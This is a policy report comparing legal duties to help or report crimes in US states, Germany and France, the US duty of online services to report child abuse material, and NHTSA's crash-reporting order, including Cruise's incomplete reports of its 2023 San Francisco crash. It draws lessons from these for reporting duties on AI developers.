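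The main case study in Kaufman's 2021 article on crimes watched online is probably that of Marina Lonina, an 18-year-old whom Ohio prosecutors accused of livestreaming her 17-year-old friend's rape on the app Periscope. Lonina's lawyers said she was filming to document the crime, but the prosecutor told CNNMoney (2016) that she "got caught up in the likes".

The model statute in the same article would settle whether people who watch such a livestream count as witnesses. In Massachusetts they almost certainly would not, because they are not at the scene. Ohio's law doesn't require witnesses to be at the scene, so it may already have bound any viewers in Ohio who understood what they were seeing. The practical difficulty would have been finding out who was behind each account, where they were, and whether they had watched long enough to know that it was a rape. A broader definition of presence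 would not establish any of this, though the platform's records might.

The statute excuses witnesses who reasonably fear that reporting would expose them or someone else to serious injury or death. Penalties include fines, probation and community service, but not jail, because Kaufman doesn't want to add to mass incarceration. The aim is reasonable, but ruling out jail works against his call for more prosecutions, since he thinks prosecutors take minor offences less seriously.

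Kaufman proposes much stricter terms for police officers who see a colleague misuse force. An officer who recklessly failed to intervene would commit a felony and could go to prison. Danger would be no excuse, because it is part of the job. In return, police departments would have to train officers in the duty and protect those who intervened from retaliation. Although this is a duty to intervene, not to report, much of it would suit a company better than the Massachusetts law does. An employer can specify which staff have to follow a rule and make sure they know about it, whereas a legislature can't make sure that bystanders know the law.

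### Redrafting the Massachusetts law

The Massachusetts legislature could fix several of these faults by changing a few words. If the duty covered any serious injury that one person inflicts on another, it would apply while the victim was still alive. Rape and armed robbery could stay on the list. The legislature could replace the words "at the scene" with a test of what the witness saw or heard, in person or online. It could also give witnesses who had kept quiet a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to come forward or answer police questions without a fine. That period should not apply during an attack, when only an immediate call can help.

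Detection is harder to fix by redrafting the law. After an attack like the one in New Bedford, the police would still need to find out who had been in the tavern and what each person had seen. The other customers would be best able to tell them, but once the two weeks had passed, any who had not reported the attack would be admitting to the same offence by talking to the police.

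## Germany and France: duties to help and to report that courts apply

German and French courts convict people who fail to help a stranger or to report a crime. These convictions are few, but they far outnumber the handful of cases known from the United States. The European duties are worded much like the American ones, so the gap may have more to do with how prosecutors and courts work than with the statutes themselves.

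In both countries, these duties come partly from dictatorships. Germany's old criminal code required people to help in an emergency only if the police asked them to. The Nazi government replaced this with a general duty in 1935, and West Germany revised the wording in 1953. France's Vichy government created a similar duty in 1941, and the post-war government rewrote it in 1945.

### Germany's duty to help

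Section 323c of the *German Criminal Code*, as translated on the government website Gesetze im Internet, makes it an offence not to help in an accident, an emergency or a danger to the public if help is necessary and the person could reasonably be expected to give it. The maximum penalty is a year in prison or a fine. *Unterlassene Hilfeleistung; Behinderung von hilfeleistenden Personen, § 323c StGB* (Heinrich, 2025), a set of notes for law students, describes a general duty to help in acute emergencies.

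German courts read "accident" broadly, as a sudden event that seriously endangers people or valuable property. Car crashes and falls at home can count, and so can rape and attempted murder. Hawaii's court could excuse people who ignored a man trapped in a duct because no crime had taken place, but the German duty to help does not require a crime.

Much as in Vermont, people need not help if doing so would put them in considerable danger or make them neglect other important duties. They also need not help once someone else is giving enough help, but this doesn't excuse people in a crowd where nobody acts. A phone call is often enough, as in Vermont, although a person who can do more may have to.

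Germany's knowledge standard is easier to meet than that of most American states. The offence must be intentional, but under German law people act with intent if they recognise that something may well be true and accept that possibility. A passer-by who thinks "he may be seriously ill, but that's not my problem" and walks on has therefore acted with intent. Vermont's act applies only to a person who "knows" of the danger, so a defendant there could argue that a suspicion is not knowledge. A passer-by who never considers that the man might be ill is innocent in both places.

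The prosecution does not have to prove that the failure to act made anything worse. The Institut für Kriminologie und Wirtschaftsstrafrecht, a German criminal law institute, explains in its teaching notes that such offences consist of failing to do the required act, whatever the result. The court therefore does not have to decide whether the victim would have lived if someone had called sooner, which is often impossible to know.

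Section 323c also applies to people who caused the accident. German courts have generally held that fear of prosecution does not excuse them from helping. Someone who created the danger may also be guilty of a much more serious offence if the victim dies. But as in Wisconsin, a driver can call an ambulance without explaining how the crash happened.

### A collapsed man in an Essen bank

On a public holiday in October 2016, an 83-year-old man collapsed while using a terminal in a bank in Essen, Germany. Security cameras recorded four customers walking past or stepping over him. A fifth customer called the emergency services after about 20 minutes, and the man died in hospital some days later.

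In September 2017 a local court fined three of the four customers between €2,400 and €3,600 each, according to DW's *Not-so-good Samaritans fined in man's death* (2017). The fourth faced separate proceedings, the Associated Press reported. German courts base fines on the offender's income as well as the seriousness of the offence, so the person who paid the most was not necessarily the most to blame.

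The defendants said they thought the man was a homeless person sleeping. The prosecution replied that he was well dressed and lying in the middle of the walkway, according to the Miami Herald's *He collapsed at an ATM* (2017). The judge, Karl-Peter Wittenberg, was not persuaded by the defendants and said "No one wanted to help," according to The Local's *Court fines three people for ignoring dying pensioner in bank*.

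The fact that an ambulance could not have saved the man did not affect the verdict. According to Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue*, a medical report found that the lack of help had not contributed to his death even in part. An American jury might have found it hard to convict on those facts, even under a statute that did not require harm.

The case was possible only because of the records. The film showed what each customer had seen and done. The police got the customers' names from the bank, which told them who had made transactions at the branch at the time, The Local reported. In the New Bedford tavern, by contrast, the police would have had to rely on customers to identify one another. An AI developer's logs and internal messages could show both what the company knew and which employees knew it.

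The fines were also large enough to give people a reason to call. A 2% chance of a €3,000 fine is an expected loss of €60, which most people would make a phone call to avoid. The same chance of Vermont's $100 fine is an expected loss of $2.

### Germany's duty to report planned crimes

Section 138 of the German criminal code imposes a narrower duty to notify than its American counterparts. It applies to anyone who receives credible information that someone is planning or carrying out one of a list of serious crimes, including murder, manslaughter, robbery, kidnapping, arson, counterfeiting, treason and some terrorist offences. The list omits rape and the sexual abuse of children, although these crimes led Massachusetts and California to pass their laws.

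The duty under section 138 exists only while someone can still prevent the crime or its result, so a person who learns of a murder the next day need not tell anyone. The Massachusetts law is almost the reverse, because witnesses to a killing may have no duty until the victim is dead. Section 138 would be a poor model for AI incident reports, many of which will describe harm that is already done.

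For most of the listed crimes, a person can warn the intended victim instead of telling the authorities. A person who stops the crime in some other way also escapes punishment. Deliberate silence carries up to five years in prison, and failing to report credible information through gross carelessness carries up to one year. None of the ten American states punishes careless silence in this way. The rule on carelessness is the part of section 138 that would best suit a company, because a warning in a large organisation can easily reach someone who forgets to pass it on.

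Clergy need not report what people tell them as pastors. Close relatives are exempt if they seriously tried to stop the crime, unless it is murder or one of a few other grave offences. Lawyers and doctors have a similar exemption. People who take part in planning a crime need not report it, because they would have to accuse themselves.

The last exemption once let a suspect avoid conviction if a court could not tell whether he had joined a plot or merely known about it. He could argue that the court had to acquit him of both taking part and failing to report. In 2010, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a court may convict such a person of failing to report even if it still suspects that he took part. Companies could make the same argument under an AI law that excused them from reporting their own offences, because a company would often be better off claiming to have committed the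 offence itself.

### Sixty-seven convictions in a year

Germany publishes a national count of court decisions for each offence, which no American state appears to do for its witness law. The figures below come from the German federal statistics office's yearly report on criminal prosecutions, *Strafverfolgung 2021* (Destatis, 2022), and include two common offences for comparison.

| Offence | People whose cases courts decided | People convicted | Share convicted |
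|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to help (section 323c(1)) | 133 | 67 | 50% |
| Obstructing people who help (section 323c(2)) | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| Failing to report a planned crime (section 138) | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| Misusing emergency calls or damaging safety equipment | 915 | 728 | 80% |
| Simple theft | 80,903 | 65,775 | 81% |

In 2021, when Germany had about 83 million people, its courts convicted about 0.8 people per million of failing to help. They convicted eight people under section 138, or about 0.1 per million, and four of the eight were under 18. They convicted about eleven times as many people of misusing emergency calls or damaging safety equipment as of failing to help.

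German courts convicted only half of the people accused of failing to help, compared with four-fifths of those accused of theft. This suggests that the offence is hard to prove even in Germany, though judges can also close a case because it is minor.

The true totals are somewhat higher. Deutscher Bundestag's *Einzelheiten zu Verurteilungen nach ausgewählten Delikten* (2025), a government reply to questions in parliament, explains that the statistics record each decision only under the most serious offence involved. If a driver carelessly injures a cyclist and leaves without helping, the statistics may list the conviction under another offence.

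However, not all of the 67 were strangers to the victim. Section 323c binds everyone, so they may include drivers who caused accidents and people whose friends overdosed in front of them. The statistics give the age and sex of those convicted but not their relationship to the victim. The rate for pure bystanders, like the customers in Essen, is therefore lower than 0.8 per million, perhaps much lower.

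Section 138 is harder to judge. In the same year, German courts convicted about 4,900 people of murder, attempted murder, manslaughter, robbery, robbery-like extortion, kidnapping or hostage-taking, all of which Section 138 covers. That is around 600 for each person convicted of failing to report a plan. Many robberies happen on impulse, and many plans are known only to the participants, who have no duty to report. Even so, it seems unlikely that only eight outsiders knew of such a plan and kept quiet.

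### Three French duties

France punishes failure to report more severely than Germany does, and in more situations. Its Penal Code has one article on giving help and two on informing the authorities.

| Article | Trigger | Main excuses | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 223-6 | Could prevent a felony or an offence against someone's physical safety by acting at once, or could help a person in danger | Risk to the witness or others | 5 years in prison and €75,000, or 7 years and €100,000 if the victim is under 15 |
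| 434-1 | Knows of a felony whose effects can still be prevented or limited, or whose perpetrators may commit further felonies that a report could prevent | Close relatives, unless the victim is a child; people bound by professional secrecy | 3 years and €45,000 |
| 434-3 | Knows of the neglect, mistreatment or sexual abuse of a child or of someone unable to protect themselves | People bound by professional secrecy, unless another law requires a report | 3 years and €45,000, or 5 years and €75,000 if the victim is under 15 |

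Article 223-6 requires people to help, either in person or by getting someone else to come. They are guilty only if they knew of the danger and chose not to act, so carelessness is not enough for a conviction. French law does not require witnesses to take any risk, whereas German law excuses them only if the danger to them is considerable.

Article 434-1 handles past events better than section 138 or the Massachusetts law. It requires people to report a completed felony only if a report could still limit the damage or stop the offender from doing it again. The same test would work well for AI incidents. A fault that has already caused harm in one company's model may cause it again, or may exist in other models, so a report would still be useful.

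French prosecutors can also charge companies with nearly all offences, and the maximum fine is five times that for a person. A company that broke article 434-1 could in principle be fined up to €225,000. German criminal law applies only to people, but the authorities can impose a separate regulatory fine on a company whose managers commit certain offences. Either fine would be small for a large AI developer.

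France recorded 64 convictions for failing to help in 1962, or about 1.4 per million people. That rate is higher than Germany's in 2021, but the French figure is too old to show how France enforces the duty today.

Other civil-law countries have similar duties. Belgium's has long covered people who only hear about the danger from someone asking for their help, and Brazil punishes those who neither help nor call the authorities. Spain ordinarily fines people who fail to help, but those who fail to help the victim of an accident they caused can go to prison for up to 18 months if they were not at fault and up to four years if they were careless. Spain therefore punishes people who created the danger more severely than bystanders, and AI developers would usually be in the first group.

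### The prosecution of Cardinal Barbarin

Most of these cases concern individuals who happened to be present. The prosecution of Philippe Barbarin, the Catholic archbishop of Lyon, is closer to an AI developer's situation, because he headed an organisation and received the information in that role.

Bernard Preynat, a priest in the Lyon area, sexually abused boy scouts in the 1970s and 1980s. Barbarin, who became archbishop in 2002, questioned Preynat about his past in 2010 and left him in his post. In 2014 one of the former scouts, by then an adult, told Barbarin what Preynat had done to him. Barbarin asked the Vatican for advice, and in early 2015 it recommended disciplining Preynat while avoiding public scandal. Preynat lost his post later that year. Barbarin never informed the prosecutors, but the former scout did so himself in June 2015.

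Prosecutors investigated Barbarin for breaking article 434-3 and dropped the case in 2016. In the United States, that would normally have ended the matter, but in France victims can summon a suspect before a criminal court themselves, and a group of former scouts did so. When the trial opened in January 2019, the prosecutor did not ask for a conviction.

The court convicted Barbarin anyway in March 2019 and gave him a six-month suspended sentence. It found that he had put avoiding a scandal ahead of discovering other victims. His silence about what he had learned in 2010 was too old to punish, so the conviction rested on his silence about the conversations that began in 2014.

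An appeal court acquitted Barbarin in January 2020, and France's highest court for criminal cases, the Court of Cassation, upheld the acquittal in April 2021. The Court of Cassation held that article 434-3 exists to protect people who cannot protect themselves. The former scouts had been children at the time of the abuse, but they were adults when they spoke to Barbarin and were able to go to the police, so he had no duty to report the abuse for them.

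Barbarin won because of the conditions that triggered the duty to report, not because evidence was lacking. There were letters and witnesses, and nobody seriously disputed that he had known about the allegations. But the article did not explicitly cover victims who had grown up, so the courts had to decide whether the duty outlasted their childhood. Criminal courts tend to settle such doubts in favour of the accused. This is right when someone's liberty is at stake, but it means that an organisation with good lawyers can benefit from any gap in the wording.

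The court also judged the need for a report by whether the known victims could complain, which leaves out other people a report might protect. A victim who speaks to a bishop may not know whether the priest still works with children, but the bishop does. AI developers are often in the bishop's position. A user harmed by a chatbot can complain about that one conversation, but only the developer can check whether the same thing has happened to thousands of others. If the duty to report ended whenever a victim could complain, many of the most useful reports would not be made.

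French courts have convicted other bishops. A court in Caen gave Pierre Pican a three-month suspended sentence in 2001 for not reporting a priest, and a court in Orléans gave André Fort an eight-month suspended sentence in 2018. The sentences were light, but they damaged the reputations of both men and of the Church. Barbarin was acquitted but still left office in March 2020. A public trial may deter the head of a well-known organisation more than the sentence does.

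### How large the gap is, and what might explain it

Vermont, Minnesota and Rhode Island are the fairest American comparison because their duties to help are about as general as Germany's. Together they have about 7.5 million people. At the German rate, their courts would convict about six people a year, or sixty in a decade, but researchers have found no prosecutions in any of the three states. An incomplete search could easily miss a few cases, but it is very unlikely to miss all of them.

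Part of the gap comes from how each country keeps records. Destatis counts every final decision, including those without a trial, while the American evidence comes mostly from reported judgments and prosecutors' memories, which can miss guilty pleas. The real ratio can't be calculated, but Germany probably applies its duty to help at least ten times as often as these three states.

Higher penalties give prosecutors and police more reason to pursue a case. A prosecutor has little reason to spend weeks on a case that can bring only a $100 fine, and the police are more likely to see an offence as serious if it can lead to prison. But a serious penalty does not seem to be enough to produce prosecutions, even when combined with a general duty. Rhode Island allows six months in jail for breaking a duty as general as Germany's. At the German rate, its courts would convict about one person a year,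 but there is no known case in roughly forty years. Florida's maximum of a year in jail matches Germany's, although its duty applies only to witnesses of sexual battery.

Prosecutors in Germany also have less freedom to ignore a case than those in America. Gesetze im Internet's *The German Code of Criminal Procedure* obliges German prosecutors to act whenever there are sufficient signs of a crime, whereas American prosecutors can decline almost any case without giving a reason. But the German rule has wide exceptions that let prosecutors drop minor cases, including failure to help, often in return for a payment. The court statistics leave out dropped cases, so they do not show how often the obligation to act makes a difference.

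France is a useful check here because its prosecutors may choose which cases to bring, and its courts have still convicted people. In both France and Germany, a prosecutor's refusal to bring a case isn't always final. French victims can start a criminal case themselves, as the former scouts did, and German victims can sometimes ask a court to order a charge. This might help explain the French convictions, though the victims of most failures to help are dead or never learn who walked past them.

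The work each case takes may matter as much as any of this. German courts can convict people of lesser offences through a penal order, a written decision that becomes final unless the accused objects. A prosecutor with good video evidence can close a simple case with a few pages of paperwork. In Vermont, a prosecutor might face a jury trial over a fine of $100. The knowledge requirement in German law is also easier to meet, and the duty is better known, partly because people must take a first-aid course before getting a driving licence.

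The countries differ in all these ways at once, so comparing two or three of them cannot separate the effects of each difference. Penalties and scope are unlikely to explain the whole gap, given Rhode Island's experience, and the French case makes it unlikely that enforcement depends on prosecutors being obliged to act. The evidence otherwise fits several explanations equally well, including the cultural one that Europeans take the duty more seriously and report more violations to the police.

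A change to one rule within one country would be a better test. France made one in 2018, when it raised the maximum penalties under articles 223-6 and 434-3 where the victim is under 15. Prosecutors' powers did not change, nor did the penalties where the victim is older. If convictions rose only in cases with victims under 15, that would be fairly good evidence that the size of the penalty affects enforcement.

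## The US duty of online companies to report child sexual abuse material

US federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual images and videos of children, once they know about it. Companies send more than 20 million reports a year under this law. The government has apparently never fined a company for failing to report, so companies probably have reasons to report other than the threat of a fine.

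### What the law requires

The duty applies to "providers", companies that let the public send messages or store and process data online, such as email services, social networks and cloud storage companies. Under *Title 18, §2258A* of the U.S. Code, a provider must report "as soon as reasonably possible" after it obtains actual knowledge of an apparent crime on a fixed list. The list covers making, sharing and possessing CSAM. In May 2024 the REPORT Act added child sex trafficking and the enticement of children for sex.

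Companies send reports to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a mostly government-funded nonprofit. NCMEC tries to work out where the suspect and the child are, then passes the report to the police there. A company must give its contact details and report the apparent crime, but *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company can choose how much detail to include. A report can therefore satisfy the law even if it contains nothing that helps identify the user.

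A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer. For later failures, the limits are $1 million and $850,000. Before the REPORT Act, the limits were $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for later ones, whatever the company's size. The current maximum for a first failure is less than Meta's revenue in five minutes. But if a court counted each unreported case as a separate failure, a large company that knowingly and wilfully failed to report a thousand cases could owe about $1 billion.

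Providers do not have to monitor their users or search for CSAM, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches by the government. If a law forced companies to search their users' accounts, courts would probably treat the companies as agents of the government, and the searches would usually need a warrant. Judges could then throw out evidence against an offender that was found without one. Grossman and colleagues conclude that a duty to search would be "unconstitutional and self-defeating".

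### Twenty-one million reports

The yearly totals below come from Grossman and colleagues up to 2023 and from NCMEC after that. In 2023, NCMEC began counting reports that involve generative AI.

| Year | All reports | Reports involving generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.1 million | Not counted |
| 2017 | 10.2 million | Not counted |
| 2020 | 21.8 million | Not counted |
| 2023 | 36.2 million | 4,700 |
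| 2024 | 20.5 million | 67,000 |
| 2025 | 21.3 million | More than 400,000 |

Reports fell in 2024 partly because the way they were counted changed. That year NCMEC began letting large platforms combine reports about the same viral image, and Meta started doing so in March, according to testimony by NCMEC's chief legal officer, Yiota Souras. Meta may also have found less abuse material because it began encrypting Messenger chats by default in December 2023, which prevents it from reading them.

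Companies send nearly all the reports. Members of the public sent about 170,000 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but only about 300 sent any reports that year, and five of them sent over three-quarters of the total.

NCMEC first counted 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, including 1.1 million from Amazon's AI division. Amazon later retracted nearly all of those, and NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now puts the total at more than 400,000. The current total includes over 145,000 reports of people using AI to alter or otherwise work with an abusive file, and over 12,000 reports of material that companies found in training data. In about half of the 400,000 reports, NCMEC could not tell how AI was used.

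Individual AI companies also report much more than they used to. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 in the first half of 2024, according to TechStory. xAI sent over 135,000 in 2025 and another 127,000 by the time it replied to a Senate inquiry in 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*. Some of this growth probably reflects more users and better detection rather than more abuse per user.

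### No known fines

There is no publicly known case in which the government has fined or prosecuted a provider for failing to report. A confidential settlement could have escaped notice, but a large fine against a well-known company would have made the news.

One possible explanation is that companies obey the law. Violations would be hard to identify, because a prosecutor would have to prove that someone at the company knew about the material and chose not to report it. Companies that send useless reports are easier to identify, but they may not be breaking the law. NCMEC's president, Michelle DeLaune (2023), told the Senate that the law does not require reports to contain substantive or consistent information.

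Politicians have mostly responded with letters. In April 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to four large technology companies that had sent fewer reports since the REPORT Act became law, according to Axios' *Blackburn presses Big Tech on REPORT Act compliance* (2025). A year later Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies, which together sent 81% of the reports in 2025.

Victims have had little success in court either. NCMEC's *Briefly*, a summary of the law on platforms' liability, describes dozens of lawsuits that judges dismissed under Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In 2025, however, a federal appeals court let two victims pursue a claim that Twitter negligently failed to report a video of them promptly. If other courts agree, lawsuits could become a bigger threat to platforms than the fines.

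### Why companies report anyway

Reporting takes little effort once a company has set up the software. The software converts each image into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of known CSAM. If it finds a match, it can send a report without anyone looking at the file. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Companies send all their reports to NCMEC through one standard form, whereas a witness in Washington State has to choose among the police, prosecutors and other officials.

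Federal law also protects providers and their staff from lawsuits and criminal charges over their reports, unless they act maliciously, recklessly or with intent to do wrong (18 U.S.C. § 2258B).

Companies also have their own reasons to remove CSAM. An employee of one platform told Grossman and colleagues that finding and removing it was "a business need". Few users or advertisers would stay with a service known for it. Unlike an AI developer's report on its own model, a CSAM report is about a user's conduct, so it rarely leads to an investigation of the company.

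The legal duty seems to matter even without fines. Platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023, when reporting it was voluntary, and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year in which the REPORT Act required it, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). The act also raised the fines for not reporting, which may have contributed. But the higher fines applied to CSAM too, and total reports did not rise above their 2023 level, though the change in counting makes the totals hard to compare. Companies may also now label cases as trafficking that they would once have reported as something else. Even so, a twelvefold increase is hard to explain without the new duty.

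### A million false alarms

Cheap, legally safe reporting encourages companies to report too much. Suppose a report costs a company *c*, and leaving an illegal image unreported costs it *L* on average, including fines and bad publicity. If *r* is the chance that a particular image is illegal, the company does best to report when

*r* > *c* / *L*

If an automated report costs 10 cents and *L* is $100, the company should report any image with more than a one in 1,000 chance of being illegal. The calculation leaves out the time that NCMEC and the police spend on the other 999, because the company doesn't pay for it.

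In 2025, Amazon reported 1,098,047 possible cases of CSAM, which it had found by scanning billions of items from the public web before using them to train AI models. In a letter to Grassley, Amazon (2026) said that its staff had since checked the reports and confirmed only 4,376, or 0.4%. It retracted the rest. A spokesperson had earlier said that Amazon deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, because a developer can discard a million harmless images out of billions with little loss. But Amazon also reported every match before anyone had checked it.

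The genuine reports were not much use at first either, because they left out the web addresses that NCMEC could have used to get the images taken down. Amazon later supplied addresses when it had them.

### What the police can use

Many reports from other companies are repetitive or incomplete. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique, according to NCMEC. It classed about a fifth of reports as "informational", because they lacked the details the police needed or concerned a viral image that many people had already reported. In more than 10% of company reports, NCMEC couldn't tell where the offence had happened.

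The complaints that NCMEC sent to Grassley show how this happens. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), only 4% of reports from the dating app Grindr included a location in 2025, down from 35% the year before. TikTok routinely reported content that had nothing to do with child exploitation, and said it was too busy with other priorities to give a date for a fix. More than 90% of xAI's reports were originally unusable because they included too little information about the user. xAI resubmitted them with more information after NCMEC complained to its sister company, X Corp. Meta (2026) objected that NCMEC's account of Meta's reports left out important context.

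The police can't investigate everything they receive. In 2023 the 61 regional task forces that handle many of the American cases received 908,762 reports, or about 40 a day each. Their federal funding came to about $45 per report, which also had to cover training and other work. Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%, according to Grossman and colleagues.

Their study, based on interviews with 66 people in the police, technology companies and elsewhere, found that the police struggle both with the number of reports and with working out which are urgent. Many weak reports make the urgent ones harder to find. For example, two reports may each describe a user who uploaded a single illegal image. One user may have shared it in outrage, while the other is abusing a child at home, and the police cannot tell from the reports which to investigate first.

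Automation makes reports easier to send, but it can add to the delay in investigating them when nobody at the company has looked at the reported file. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the police need a warrant to open such a file, though other courts disagree. In 40% of the usable reports with files that went to the task forces in 2023, the company had not marked any file as viewed or publicly available.

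NCMEC could reduce these problems by telling companies exactly what to include, but it avoids putting such advice in writing. Courts have treated NCMEC as part of the government, so detailed instructions might turn the companies' searches into government searches. It contacts companies privately and publishes a list of those whose reports lack essential information. One company told Grossman and colleagues that NCMEC's email was so kind that the company missed how serious the problem was, and investigated only after learning that it would be on the list.

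Public pressure seems to work on larger companies as well. In August 2026 NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved their reports since the inquiry began, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has staff check matches from the public web before reporting them. The companies made these changes in only four months, without being fined. Grassley's office has an interest in advertising its success, but the changes are specific enough to check.

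### The choice not to look

Pressure of this kind works best on companies that already report. In 2023 Facebook sent 17.8 million reports and Apple sent 267, although many of Apple's products store or send users' images. Telegram, a messaging service based outside the United States, sent none. Grossman and colleagues suggest that companies that send more reports may be putting more effort into finding CSAM. The figures are therefore weak evidence of which services have the most CSAM.

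A company that searches for child sexual abuse material takes on burdens that other companies avoid. Its staff may have to look at disturbing images and testify in court, and its many reports can make it look worse than a competitor that finds nothing. Searching also gives the company the knowledge that triggers its duty to report. A higher fine for failing to report makes that knowledge riskier to have, so raising the fine alone could encourage companies to search less.

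Courts sometimes treat deliberately avoiding the truth as a form of knowledge, as they do in Wisconsin. That rule might apply to a manager who refused to open a complaint about a particular user, but it is unlikely to apply to a company that decided not to scan at all, because the statute expressly allows this.

A reporting law can therefore produce many reports with few penalties, as long as reporting is easy and companies want to find the problem. Most large platforms want to find CSAM. An AI developer has more mixed motives for investigating its own model, because it needs to fix faults but may not want a record of them. A duty to report only known incidents would let the developer decide how hard to look for them.

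Australia has dealt with part of this problem by letting a regulator order companies to answer questions. In February 2023 the regulator ordered Twitter, now X, to report on child abuse material on its platform. A court eventually fined the company A$650,000 for failing to respond properly (Cosoleto, *X Corp fined $650k for failing to respond to eSafety Commissioner notice*). The penalty took more than three years, but the regulator didn't have to prove that X knew about any particular image.

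American legislators also have more freedom in regulating AI than in regulating CSAM. The Fourth Amendment makes it hard to order a company to search its users' private messages for crimes, but it is a much smaller obstacle to a law that requires a developer to test its own model and record what goes wrong.

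## Cruise and the duty to report crashes of self-driving cars

Since 2021, companies in the United States have had to report crashes of self-driving cars to the federal government. Unlike the duty to report CSAM, this duty has led to fines. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street, and Cruise left the dragging out of its reports. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later, and Cruise eventually paid about $2.1 million in fines.

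### The Standing General Order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, can require any company to file reports or answer questions. In June 2021 it used that power to issue Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report certain crashes of self-driving cars. Until then, NHTSA had few sources of timely information about such crashes, and those sources varied between manufacturers, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). NHTSA uses the reports to look for defects that might require a recall.

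The order binds named companies, including carmakers, suppliers of parts and software, and operators of driverless fleets. It covers driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and brake while a human driver stays responsible, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current reporting rules. It applies to crashes on public roads if the system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. A company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing, and most lesser crashes that damage property go into a monthly report. If a company later learns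 something materially new about a serious crash, it must update its report by the middle of the following month.

The deadline runs from the moment the company has "notice" of the crash. NHTSA defines notice as information from any source, including news articles, customer complaints and lawsuits, whether or not the company has checked it. This standard is much stricter than that of most witness laws, which require actual knowledge. A company cannot delay reporting by investigating slowly. If it lacks some of the facts, it must send what it has and explain what is missing.

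The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. Fines for a single late report would take almost 14 years to reach that limit, so the limit matters only when a company mishandles many reports.

NHTSA amended the order in August 2021 and again in 2023 and 2025. At the time of the San Francisco crash, companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to send an updated report on the tenth day. The 2025 amendment extended the first deadline to five days and dropped the ten-day report. The order now runs until April 2028.

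### The crash and the reports

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, allowed Cruise to charge fares for driverless rides in San Francisco. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing in the city and drove away. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car with nobody at the wheel. The car braked hard but ran her over before stopping. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour.

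Cruise employees had a video of the dragging by the morning after the crash, when they spoke to NHTSA by videoconference. They described the crash without mentioning the dragging, then tried to show the video, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. These details come from *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a press release by the U.S. Attorney's Office in San Francisco.

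Later that day Cruise sent NHTSA the full video and filed its one-day report. The report was supposed to include "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise left out everything the car did after it first stopped, both in this report and in the ten-day report on 11 October. Cruise first described the dragging in an updated report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, its 2024 settlement with Cruise.

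California's regulators waited longer for the video. On 3 October a Cruise employee phoned a CPUC analyst, who already knew of the crash from the news. According to her sworn statement to the CPUC (2023), he told her that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. The CPUC asked for video two days later, and Cruise sent the full recording on 19 October.

KTVU's *Cruise fined $1.5M for not fully reporting crashes involving AV robotaxis* indicates that NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, then learned of the dragging from NHTSA, according to the law firm JNY Law. If so, the DMV found out because another regulator had the full recording and was willing to discuss it.

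Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation. Some employees may still have thought that the video was disclosure enough, since someone trying to hide what it showed would be unlikely to send it to a regulator. On the day the DMV suspended its permits, Cruise also claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators. The CPUC considered this misleading because the agency had waited 15 days for a full account.

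### Five penalties in thirteen months

Regulators and prosecutors imposed five penalties between them, each with its own legal basis.

| Date | Authority | Penalty | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | DMV | Suspension of driverless permits | State rule on unreasonable risks to the public |
| October 2023 | CPUC | Automatic suspension of driverless passenger service | Condition of Cruise's permission to carry passengers |
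| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 | Section 5378(b) of the state's Public Utilities Code |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million and two years of oversight | Federal vehicle safety law |
| November 2024 | Justice Department | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution | Crime of falsifying records in a federal investigation |

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit 22 days after the crash and did not need a trial to do so. The suspension automatically ended Cruise's right to carry passengers without a driver, because the CPUC had made that right depend on the DMV permit. The fines came eight to thirteen months after the crash.

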